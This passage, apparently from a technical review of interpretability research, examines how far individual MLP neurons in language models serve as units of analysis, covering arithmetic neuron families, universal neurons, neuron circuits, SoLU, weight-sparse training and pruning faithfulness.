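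The difference in layers suggests that the earlier and later neurons do different jobs. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 mostly build the representation of a + b, while those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. If Llama works similarly, the neurons in layer 18 compute the sum as a set of angles, and the later neurons use those angles to choose the right digits. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for a + b explained Llama's activity less well than it explained the other two models' activity. They suspect that Llama's gated MLPs allow it to use additional methods.

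Whether a neuron counts as a heuristic or as a member of a family depends partly on how it is described. Nikankin and colleagues would label a neuron that responds to results of 4, 9, 14 and so on as a heuristic for remainder 4 after division by 5. Feucht and colleagues would put the same neuron in the period-5 family. A neuron with a long period has only one or two stretches of high activation over the numbers in a test, so it could look like a detector for a range. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes, based on a small exploratory analysis, that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits that handle one digit at a time.

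The two accounts differ more over whether the neurons work together. On the heuristic account, each neuron independently supports certain answers, while on the family account a neuron's output makes sense only as one arrow in a total. In layer 18, the results favour the family account, because the neurons' combined output points to the right angle even though their individual arrows point elsewhere. Nikankin and colleagues also found that problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons than those it got right, but that the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. This fits either account, since both depend on a total. Showing that one layer adds angles doesn't show that the thousands of heuristic neurons in other layers, or those for multiplication and division, do the same.

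The accounts also differ on whether a neuron has one period. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input to each of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons with waves of all four periods. Replacing the real inputs with these fits preserved about 75% of the performance, but a fit with four periods doesn't show that a neuron has only one period.

Last-digit neurons aren't simple waves either. If a neuron responded only to sums ending in 7, 2/9 of its variance would be at period 10 and the rest at shorter periods, such as 5 and 2. Some of the neurons that Arora and colleagues found respond more broadly, though. One in layer 19 contributes to sums ending in 8 and in 9, as a smooth wave might.

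This may explain why their search found only one neuron for multiples of 5, while Feucht and colleagues found a period-5 family. A wave neuron can support the right answer whether its activation is positive or negative, so its contribution doesn't have to single out one remainder.

### Comparison with the small transformer

The table compares Llama's layer 18 with the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113.

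| | Small transformer | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 (periods of about 2.2 to 8.1); they change with the starting weights | Periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 |
| Neurons in families | 433 of 512 (85%) | 28 of 14,336 (0.2%) |
| Purity | One frequency explains over 85% of each neuron's variance | One visible period per neuron, matched by its output vector; no comparable percentage |
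| Activation function | ReLU | SiLU, in a gated MLP |
| Coverage | Replacing the 433 neurons with formulas leaves accuracy unchanged | Keeping only the 28 in this layer lowers addition accuracy from 95% to 86% |

The frequencies differ because the tasks differ. For a prime modulus, no frequency has an inherent advantage, so the starting weights can determine which ones the network uses. Decimal numbers make periods such as 2, 5 and 10 useful, and Llama uses these periods even for months, where a period of 12 would seem more natural.

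The evidence on purity is much stronger for the small transformer. Nobody has measured how much of each Llama neuron's variance its main period explains, and a neuron can have a visible period without following a smooth wave. For example, a neuron that responded to exactly one remainder out of five would have half its variance at period 5 and half at period 2.5. These components could still belong to one basic pattern, as the harmonics of a square wave do.

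The coverage figures aren't equivalent either. The formulas for the small transformer replaced the neurons' activations, while the Llama experiment kept the real activations and removed the rest of the layer. Llama's other layers remained intact, including the later MLPs that help produce the answer. The 86% therefore measures the 28 neurons' share of layer 18's contribution, not their share of the whole calculation.

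Feucht and colleagues studied one model and mainly one layer, and they warn that the mechanism may not carry over to other models. *Convergent Evolution* supports this caution, finding that models can share Fourier structure while other aspects of their number representations depend on the data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser. Even within Llama, the weekday results are less tidy. Sums copied from weekday questions came out four higher than expected if Monday counts as 1, and Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

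They also selected the neurons before grouping them. Nanda and colleagues fitted all 512 neurons in their layer and could count those that did not follow one frequency. In Llama, the neurons below the 0.4 threshold might include some that mix several periods or contribute weakly to several families.

Some neurons with long periods are probably missing from the set of 28. When only those 28 were left in the layer, most of the additional errors on addition occurred when both numbers were large. All six periods also divide 100 evenly, so 14 and 114 have the same angle in every family. The model usually tells such sums apart in ordinary addition, so it must get that information from other neurons or other parts of the network.

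Finally, the tests of these neurons used arithmetic and questions about dates and times, so they don't show what the neurons do in other text. The automatically generated descriptions of the last-digit neurons suggest that this limitation could matter. One neuron almost perfectly identified sums ending in 1, but its description doesn't mention digits and instead describes it as responding to the word "and" before lists.

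## Neurons as units of analysis for ordinary language

In arithmetic, researchers know roughly what to look for, because a neuron that helps with addition should track a period, a digit or a range of sums. They have no such list for ordinary language. The sparse probes that Gurnee and colleagues used in 2023 could only find neurons for features already labelled, such as French text. To learn how useful neurons are as units for language in general, researchers have to select neurons without knowing what they represent, or start from a behaviour and trace it back to the neurons that produce it.

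### Neurons that recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT2-medium, each trained from different random starting weights. They expected "universal" neurons, those that appear in every version, to be more likely to represent a single thing.

For each neuron in one version, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search on approximately rotated copies of the layers and computed each neuron's excess correlation:

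excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a rotated coordinate)

If a neuron's highest correlation is 0.8 with other neurons and 0.25 with rotated coordinates, its excess is 0.55. They counted neurons with an excess above 0.5 as universal, but noted that no threshold is principled.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.3%) passed the test for universality. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT2-small. Larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues would need to train larger models several times to confirm this.

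Universal neurons have activations that resemble those of monosemantic neurons. Their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very high, as expected if each neuron responds to one uncommon feature. The other neurons' pre-activations mostly follow a bell curve. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so these neurons probably do something useful.

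*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and increased in number, especially in deeper layers. Over 80% of them remained universal at later stages. Ablating them significantly raised the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on predictions.

Gurnee and colleagues took the low share as another sign that single neurons are the wrong units for explaining most of what a network does. That conclusion seems reasonable, but the count could miss some meaningful neurons. A feature might have its own neuron in one run and be split between two in another, leaving the first neuron without a close match. The count could also include polysemantic neurons that match across runs on common features and differ only on rare ones.

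### Families of universal neurons

To sort the universal neurons, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test used a yes-or-no label, such as whether a token contains a digit, and measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explained. They found these main families:

| Family | What activates the neurons |
|---|---|
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word |
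| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
| Position | The token's distance from the start of the text |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and other grammatical properties |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medicine or places in Japan |

The unigram and position neurons are mostly in the first few layers, and the previous-token neurons are most common in layers 4 to 6. Syntax neurons appear throughout the model. Semantic neurons are the hardest to test for automatically, so the tests probably missed many of them.

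These families are looser than the ones in modular addition, where all the neurons in a family share a frequency and their outputs make sense only when added together. Some unigram neurons in language models, for example, respond to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters. The neurons for A and B belong to the same type, but they represent different features and don't combine to compute anything.

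Near-duplicate neurons are a closer parallel. GPT2-medium, for example, has 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text, although one neuron with a larger output vector could seemingly have the same effect. Few of the duplicates have nearly identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues think favours two explanations. The neurons may share a common feature but each also respond to different rare ones, which would make them polysemantic. Or each may estimate the same feature with different errors, making their sum more accurate than any single neuron.

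The neurons' effects on the output provide some support for the second explanation. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the matrix that produces the logits, which shows approximately which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Some neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower them. Neurons that raise logits become common after the middle of the model, while neurons that lower them dominate at the very end. The year-suppressing neurons are most active when the next token is a year, which would make sense if several neurons together raise and lower the same logits to produce a well-calibrated probability.

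A few neurons affect the model's confidence instead of particular tokens. One neuron in the last layer has a large output vector that barely changes any logit directly. But it increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides everything else by a larger number. This shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident. If there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, halving the logits would change their probabilities from 88% and 12% to 73% and 27%. Another neuron, one layer earlier, has a nearly opposite output vector and makes the model more confident. We couldn't work out what these neurons do from the text that activates them.

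### Faithfulness and completeness

Arora and colleagues instead started from a behaviour, subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the model's performance, m, as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the incorrect form, such as "are" minus "is" for "The parents".

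A circuit is a small part of the network that can produce a behaviour. Here it is a set of nodes, each of which is one neuron at one token of the sentence. To test a circuit, Arora and colleagues set every node outside it to its average activation and ran the model. They then did the reverse, setting only the circuit's own nodes to their averages. The two scores are

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

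completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

where m₀ is the performance when all the nodes are at their averages. Suppose the full model scores 4 and m₀ is 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still scores 0.4, the completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can do its job.

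When the nodes are MLP neurons, the attention heads remain active in all these runs. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means that the circuit reproduces the MLP neurons' contribution to agreement, not that it explains the whole computation.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Testing every set of neurons would be impossible, so Arora and colleagues estimated each node's importance and kept the highest-scoring ones. They first used integrated gradients, a method that moves a node's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, averages the gradient of m along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation.

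Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output, at similar levels of faithfulness and completeness. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had used the MLP output to represent the neurons, which put neurons at a disadvantage. A single neuron typically changes all 4,096 coordinates of the output, so reproducing its effect can take many of them.

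With integrated gradients, circuits of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons. A second method, RelP, closed this gap. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result on the given sentence. For example, it holds the attention weights and the RMSNorm divisor fixed. In a gated MLP, the product of the gate g and the up projection u is still nonlinear. Multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives gu + gu, twice the correct total, so RelP halves the gradient at this step.

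With RelP, about 200 nodes brought both scores close to perfect on held-out sentences. A six-token sentence has about 2.75 million nodes. Arora and colleagues used RelP only to select the circuit and tested the circuit on the original model, so this result doesn't depend on the linear approximation being accurate. MLP activations also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and in Llama when they selected nodes without paired sentences.

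The connections between the neurons are less sparse. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 most important neurons and removed the weakest connections between them. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness just over 80%. Someone could list the neurons in the smaller circuit, but would find it much harder to follow how they work together.

### What a small circuit shows about its neurons

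Arora and colleagues suggest that MLP activations give smaller circuits than MLP outputs because the activation function gives the activations a privileged basis. But the activations also have more coordinates, 14,336 per layer instead of 4,096, so either difference could explain the smaller circuits. A rotation baseline would separate the two explanations, because rotating the activations changes only their axes, but Arora and colleagues didn't test one.

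A rotated copy would probably have needed a much larger circuit. If one neuron carries an effect by itself, a random rotation would spread that effect over all 14,336 coordinates, and the largest 1,800 or so would account for only half of it. So the axes probably matter, but it isn't clear how much of the hundredfold difference they explain.

Even if the neuron axes are responsible, a small circuit could consist of polysemantic neurons. For example, a neuron might respond to both plural nouns and HTTP requests. The test sentences contain no HTTP requests, so in this experiment the neuron would behave like one that responds only to plurals. Faithfulness and completeness measure whether the neurons are enough for the task and whether the model can do without them, so neither score depends on what the neurons do in other text.

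The neurons' descriptions raise the same concern. A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and an automatic test kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. In a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", many of the most important neurons have descriptions that seem unrelated to grammatical number. One mentions production processes in the chemical industry, and another the word "Times".

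Some of the descriptions are poor. One neuron's description mentions "podem", which looks irrelevant unless the reader knows it is Portuguese for "they can". In the text that activates this neuron most strongly, Arora and colleagues found plural subjects in English on the negative side and, less consistently, plural verb forms in Spanish and Portuguese on the positive side. Another neuron is positive at the end of English phrases that join two names with "and", and negative on plural words in other languages. Both neurons track grammatical number, but the sign depends on the language, so neither is a simple plural detector. Arora and colleagues published such an analysis for only five neurons, so for most of the others it is unclear whether the neuron is polysemantic or its description is wrong.

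The comparison with SAEs has a similar limitation, because the size of a circuit doesn't show which kind of unit is easier to understand. Arora and colleagues argue that another advantage of neurons is that they leave no reconstruction error, whereas an SAE circuit can include its error as a node that nobody can interpret. Neurons also need no extra training and avoid feature splitting and absorption. These are good practical reasons to try neurons first. But a randomly rotated copy of the layer would also reproduce the activations exactly, so the lack of error doesn't show that neurons are meaningful units.

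### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a task that requires an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found features for these steps in a different model, using cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce the output of MLP layers.

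In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, RelP picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question, not counting 12 that Arora and colleagues removed by hand because they were active on every task. The researchers then chose 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

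To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations of all the neurons in a group by a number between −4 and 4 and checked whether the model's most likely answer changed. It did for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model still named a state capital, but one from another state. General damage to the model would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

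By rescaling only one neuron, whose description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, Arora and colleagues could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is some of the clearest evidence that a single neuron can be a useful unit in a task about language and facts.

The groups are weaker evidence for neuron families. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and their account leaves out the other 234. The "say Austin" group includes a neuron whose description is about words ending in "un", and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. In the arithmetic layer of Llama, researchers could group neurons by their output vectors and check the groups against the neurons' activations. The capitals groups have no comparable independent check, although the steering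 results support most of them.

In another task, the model had to give the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons distinguished the languages, and tens distinguished the words or properties such as size and temperature. One early-layer neuron's description includes both German and Spanish words for "cold". But Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for the idea of an opposite, so some steps in a computation may not correspond to any single neuron.

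### Splitting a neuron into parts

If a neuron mixes several features, researchers can try to separate them instead of replacing the neuron with an SAE. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this using only the model's weights. They multiply one of a neuron's weight vectors by the matrix that produces the logits, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. If the neuron is about one concept, a few related tokens should have extreme values and the rest should be close to average, so the kurtosis should be high. In two models, the typical neuron that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept had higher kurtosis than 90% to 95% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

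Their method, ROTATE, looks for a vector v that has high kurtosis but still points in roughly the same direction as w. It minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. They call the result a vocabulary channel. The method then hides the tokens that contributed most to this channel and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Despite the name, it doesn't rotate the whole layer as a rotation baseline does. It turns one neuron's weight vector towards different groups of tokens.

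Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model described each channel, then wrote examples that fit the description and examples that didn't. The channel passed if the fitting examples activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others. In Llama, 71% of channels passed in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22, compared with at most 49% for SAE features matched to the same neurons and 25% or less by chance. In Gemma, 46% to 47% passed, again more than for the SAE features. They call this score faithfulness and also report a completeness score. Both measure how well the channels describe a neuron, with higher scores being better, and neither is comparable with the scores that Arora and colleagues use for circuits.

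Removing a channel from a neuron's weights reduced the neuron's response to the matching text and preserved its response to other text, which is good evidence that at least some channels are real parts of the neuron. But many channels failed this test, including more than half of those in Gemma. The method also runs the same number of searches for every neuron, so we can't infer how many features a neuron has from its number of channels. And it may miss features that don't correspond to a group of tokens, such as a token's position in the text.

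*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits neurons by their activations instead. One language model describes the text that activates a neuron most strongly, another breaks the description into separate conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups similar conditions. The method then rewrites each group's description to better predict the neuron's activations. This gave an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

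These numbers may exaggerate how polysemantic the neurons are. One Llama neuron's three meanings were the name "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and the names of populated places in general. These look like narrower and broader descriptions of one feature. Another neuron's six meanings were all related to computer code. The choice of neurons may also matter. Liu and colleagues studied the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, whereas the universal neurons in GPT-2 tend to be active less often than others. A sample of rarely active neurons might have contained more monosemantic ones. On the other hand, the method starts from each neuron's strongest activations, so it can miss meanings that activate the neuron only weakly.

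### Grammatical number without neurons

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) also studied subject-verb agreement in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, but they rejected neurons as units from the start. They argue that early researchers had no good reason to assume that individual positions in a vector mean something. Instead, they trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in Pythia-70M and looked for features that distinguish singular from plural.

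Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in the first MLP block that marks plural nouns. When they lowered it on a plural subject, the model tended to choose singular verbs. Raising it on a singular subject favoured plural verbs, but less strongly. The features for singular nouns were also less effective. They conclude that the model probably marks plurals and treats singular as the default. They report similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

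Their study also shows how easy it is to misread a feature, and neurons can be misread in the same ways. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when they raised it artificially. But in sentences like "The dog that the women see", its normal value depended on the second noun, "women", so the model wasn't using it to make the main verb agree with "dog". Another feature seemed to mark plural nouns in general but responded specifically to plural words for people, such as "children". Searching for features with gradients was also unreliable. In one set of sentences, the search found only one of three plural features, although changing the other two directly also affected the verb.

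Solinsky and Pakhomov measured agreement with 367 pairs of verb forms at once, because a single pair such as "is" and "are" can mix number with other differences, such as tense. Arora and colleagues used one pair for each sentence, so some of their 200 nodes might reflect the choice of verb as well as its number.

But the study doesn't show that SAE features are better units than neurons for grammar. Solinsky and Pakhomov's main objection to neurons is that one can change a network's basis without changing its behaviour. They acknowledge that this objection fails when there is an activation function, and that functions such as GELU do somewhat concentrate meaning in single neurons. Their SAEs decompose the outputs of the blocks, which have no privileged basis, and they didn't trace a circuit through the MLP neurons for comparison.

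## Whether training can make language-model neurons cleaner

Arora and colleagues found circuits for grammar and state capitals in ordinary language models, whose developers weren't trying to make neurons easy to interpret. Other researchers have changed a model's design or training to give each neuron a clearer meaning. Their results also help explain why neurons mix features. If the usual design causes the mixing, a different design should give cleaner neurons with little loss in performance. If superposition causes it, cleaner neurons should make the model worse at predicting text, or the mixing should reappear somewhere else.

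### SoLU and the reward for large activations

Anthropic researchers made an early attempt in 2022. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU, which is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x), with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax raises e to the power of each number in a list and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. A number that is a few units larger than another gets a much larger share. GELU multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by a factor that depends only on that neuron, whereas SoLU's factor also depends on the other neurons in the layer.

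For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), because the two large values get nearly all of the softmax weight. It also weakens features that are spread over several neurons. A feature of length 4 could lie on one neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), or on four, as (2, 2, 2, 2). GELU leaves both with a length close to 4. SoLU leaves the first at about 3.8 but multiplies each value in the second by one quarter, which cuts its length to 1. Both functions privilege the neuron axes, but SoLU also encourages the network to align features with them.

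SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using it performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a layer normalisation after SoLU. With that change, models of 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models whose size was within about 5% of theirs.

Some of the researchers then rated 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and five matching ordinary ones, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it, and rated it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were rated interpretable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the rates were 42%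 and 33%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance.

Part of the gain in interpretable neurons came from the extra normalisation. A 16-layer model with this normalisation but without SoLU had a share of interpretable neurons about halfway between those of the baseline model and the SoLU model.

The researchers later became more pessimistic about these ratings, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones. The problem is especially serious for SoLU, which by design enlarges strong activations relative to weak ones.

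### Features hidden by layer normalisation

Because layer normalisation divides by the overall size of the activations, multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the result. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, which therefore cancels:

LN(x × softmax(x)) = LN(x × e^x)

When SoLU shrinks a whole vector because its features are spread out, the normalisation enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this produces two tiers of features. Large inputs still dominate small ones, since x × e^x is about 15 times as large for 4 as for 2, so a feature on a single neuron outweighs the rest when it is present. When no such feature is present, the normalisation scales up the faint, spread-out features, and the next matrix can use them.

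To check this, one of the researchers sorted about 1,000 pieces of text for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations came from unrelated text much more often after the normalisation than before it. The test was informal and unblinded. But if the explanation is right, someone who looked only at SoLU's output could miss these features and wrongly believe they understood the layer.

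As superposition predicts, performance fell when SoLU made it harder for the model to spread features across neurons, and recovered when normalisation let the model spread them again. Elhage and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence for superposition. The normalisation may also have helped for other reasons, since they first added it to make training easier.

### Training with most weights at zero

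In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the weights instead of changing the activation function. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and lowered the number over the first half of training, until the sparsest models kept about one in 1,000. A weight set to zero could return if a later update made it large enough. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network.

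The limit on nonzero weights privileges the neuron axes, because rotating a layer would fill its mostly zero matrices with nonzero numbers. It also privileges the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special status in an ordinary transformer. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few of these coordinates, so spreading a feature over many of them uses up more of the few nonzero weights allowed. A note from the same project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, adds that the remaining connections contain no interference weights, the obstacle that Olah and colleagues had described.

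To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue some code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable is a set or a string.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node was a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads or writes one residual coordinate. They gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. They held switched-off nodes at their average activation. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

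Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The main measure of size was the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between the circuit's nodes. A dense model has nearly every possible edge, so a sparse model would have fewer edges even if its circuit had as many nodes. A later replication counted nodes instead and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. The difference on the third task was weaker and less consistent.

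The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP block responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. These neurons look very clean, but Gao and colleagues chose this circuit partly because it seemed simple. Only some of its nodes represented a single thing across all the training data. In circuits for more complex tasks, features were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less so than in dense models.

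For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the model easier to interpret, because its circuits were smaller, but worsened its predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones.

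Researchers have also tried to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one, by training the two together with maps between their activations. In a preliminary result, when they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark coordinate and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

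Pruning selects the nodes that make the pruned model do well, which may not be the ones the full model relies on. Earlier researchers got good performance on vision tasks by taking a network with random weights and switching off parts of it.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained small two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them on language tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. The resulting circuits looked interpretable, but four results suggest that they misrepresent the models.

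Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task. The model had to continue prompts such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

Second, a circuit could leave out an important step. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last token back to the name. The pruned circuit had no nodes for directing attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names.

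Third, some nodes changed meaning. One was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The fourth result concerns sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned with examples in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. This shortcut fails when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender cases right, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut. Of Drori's 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that almost always got same-gender cases wrong.

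Layer normalisation may be part of the problem here too. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, and the final normalisation then enlarges the few contributions that remain. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a related effect in vision transformers whose weights were pruned after training. With the normalisation fixed, the pruned models' circuits were slightly larger than the original model's, although they looked far simpler when it wasn't fixed. These models weren't trained to be sparse from the start, so the result may not apply to Gao and colleagues' models.

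Drori criticises the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself works. It may also matter that Drori, unlike the original study, set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have given more faithful ones. A commenter on the post was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite in their own experiments. But the commenter also called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change their behaviour "very crisp".

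Another reply explained that a circuit can mislead because, in a large network, one can often choose a set of nodes whose removal causes errors that cancel out, leaving the right answer. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, and accepting a circuit only if it works for the worst choice. The commenter suspected that recent work on neuron circuits has the same problem, but hadn't checked. The agreement circuits that Arora and colleagues found are probably less vulnerable, because the team ranked neurons by estimated importance and didn't train switches to reach a low loss.

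Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits would not pass the strictest tests of faithfulness, but they had some evidence from the full, unpruned model. Their circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model and dense models of similar ability both made this mistake. They also found that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly harmed its performance on the circuit's task. At least the bracket circuit therefore seems to describe something the full model does.

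### Neurons without the usual nonlinearity

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, started from mixture-of-experts models. These split an MLP block into many smaller networks, called experts, and use a router to choose a few for each token. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons in such models are less polysemantic than those in dense models. They linked this to the router, which gives each expert only a restricted range of text.

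Schug reduced each expert to a single neuron and removed its activation function. For an input x, neuron i has the activation

a_i = s_i × (u_i · x) if the layer selects it, and 0 otherwise.

Here u_i contains the neuron's input weights, and s_i is a score from a small gating network. The layer is divided into 16 channels, and each selects its eight highest-scoring neurons. According to the paper's scaling rule, a layer in the 4-billion-parameter model has about 160,000 neurons, of which at most 128 are active on any token.

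The neuron axes are still special because the layer scores and selects each neuron separately. It also multiplies each neuron by its score, much as a gated MLP does. If two neurons were always selected together with equal scores, rotating their input and output weights together would not change the layer's output, so the axes of that pair would be arbitrary. The axes matter only because the neurons' scores differ between tokens.

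An elementwise activation function is therefore only one way to privilege the neuron basis. Isotropic functions can test what happens without a privileged basis, but removing ReLU or GELU from a network doesn't test this if selection then privileges the basis instead.

Removing the activation function improved performance. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.2 without one, 20.6 with SiLU, 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. Replacing the MLP blocks of ordinary transformers with these layers also improved perplexity for the same number of arithmetic operations. Using fewer operations may not make training faster, since current hardware works best with dense matrices.

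The evidence about interpretability is much weaker and comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories. Schug compared the sets of scores that the gating network produced for different tokens. Names tended to get similar scores, as did forms of the verb "to be". For the name "Max", the closest matches in other stories included many other names. Some tokens, such as "wore", had no close or meaningful matches.

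Schug also tested prompts such as "The turtle was", which the model should complete with "slow". Swapping in the scores from a prompt about a different noun moved the prediction towards that noun's adjective, but only moderately. The effect was larger when Schug swapped the scores at the noun than at the last token, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact when it processes the noun.

Schug ran these tests on groups of neurons and didn't rate single neurons. The groups may also result partly from the gating network, which builds each neuron's score from two parts, each shared with other neurons. Neurons that share a part tend to be active together, whatever they represent. Schug also didn't repeat the interpretability tests with an activation function, so only the improvement in perplexity is clearly due to removing that function.

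### Giving each expert its own output coordinate

*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) creates a privileged basis in the MLP output, which normally lacks one. Each expert reads the whole input but writes to only one coordinate of the output. The router chooses 38 of 768 experts for each token, so at most 38 coordinates change.

A language model described each coordinate from the 20 pieces of text that activated it most, then rated how well the description fitted the next 20. To correct for vague descriptions, Mankash and colleagues also rated a description borrowed from another coordinate. If a coordinate's own description scores r and the borrowed one scores q, the coordinate's specificity is (r − q)/(1 − q).

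| Model | Own coordinates | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
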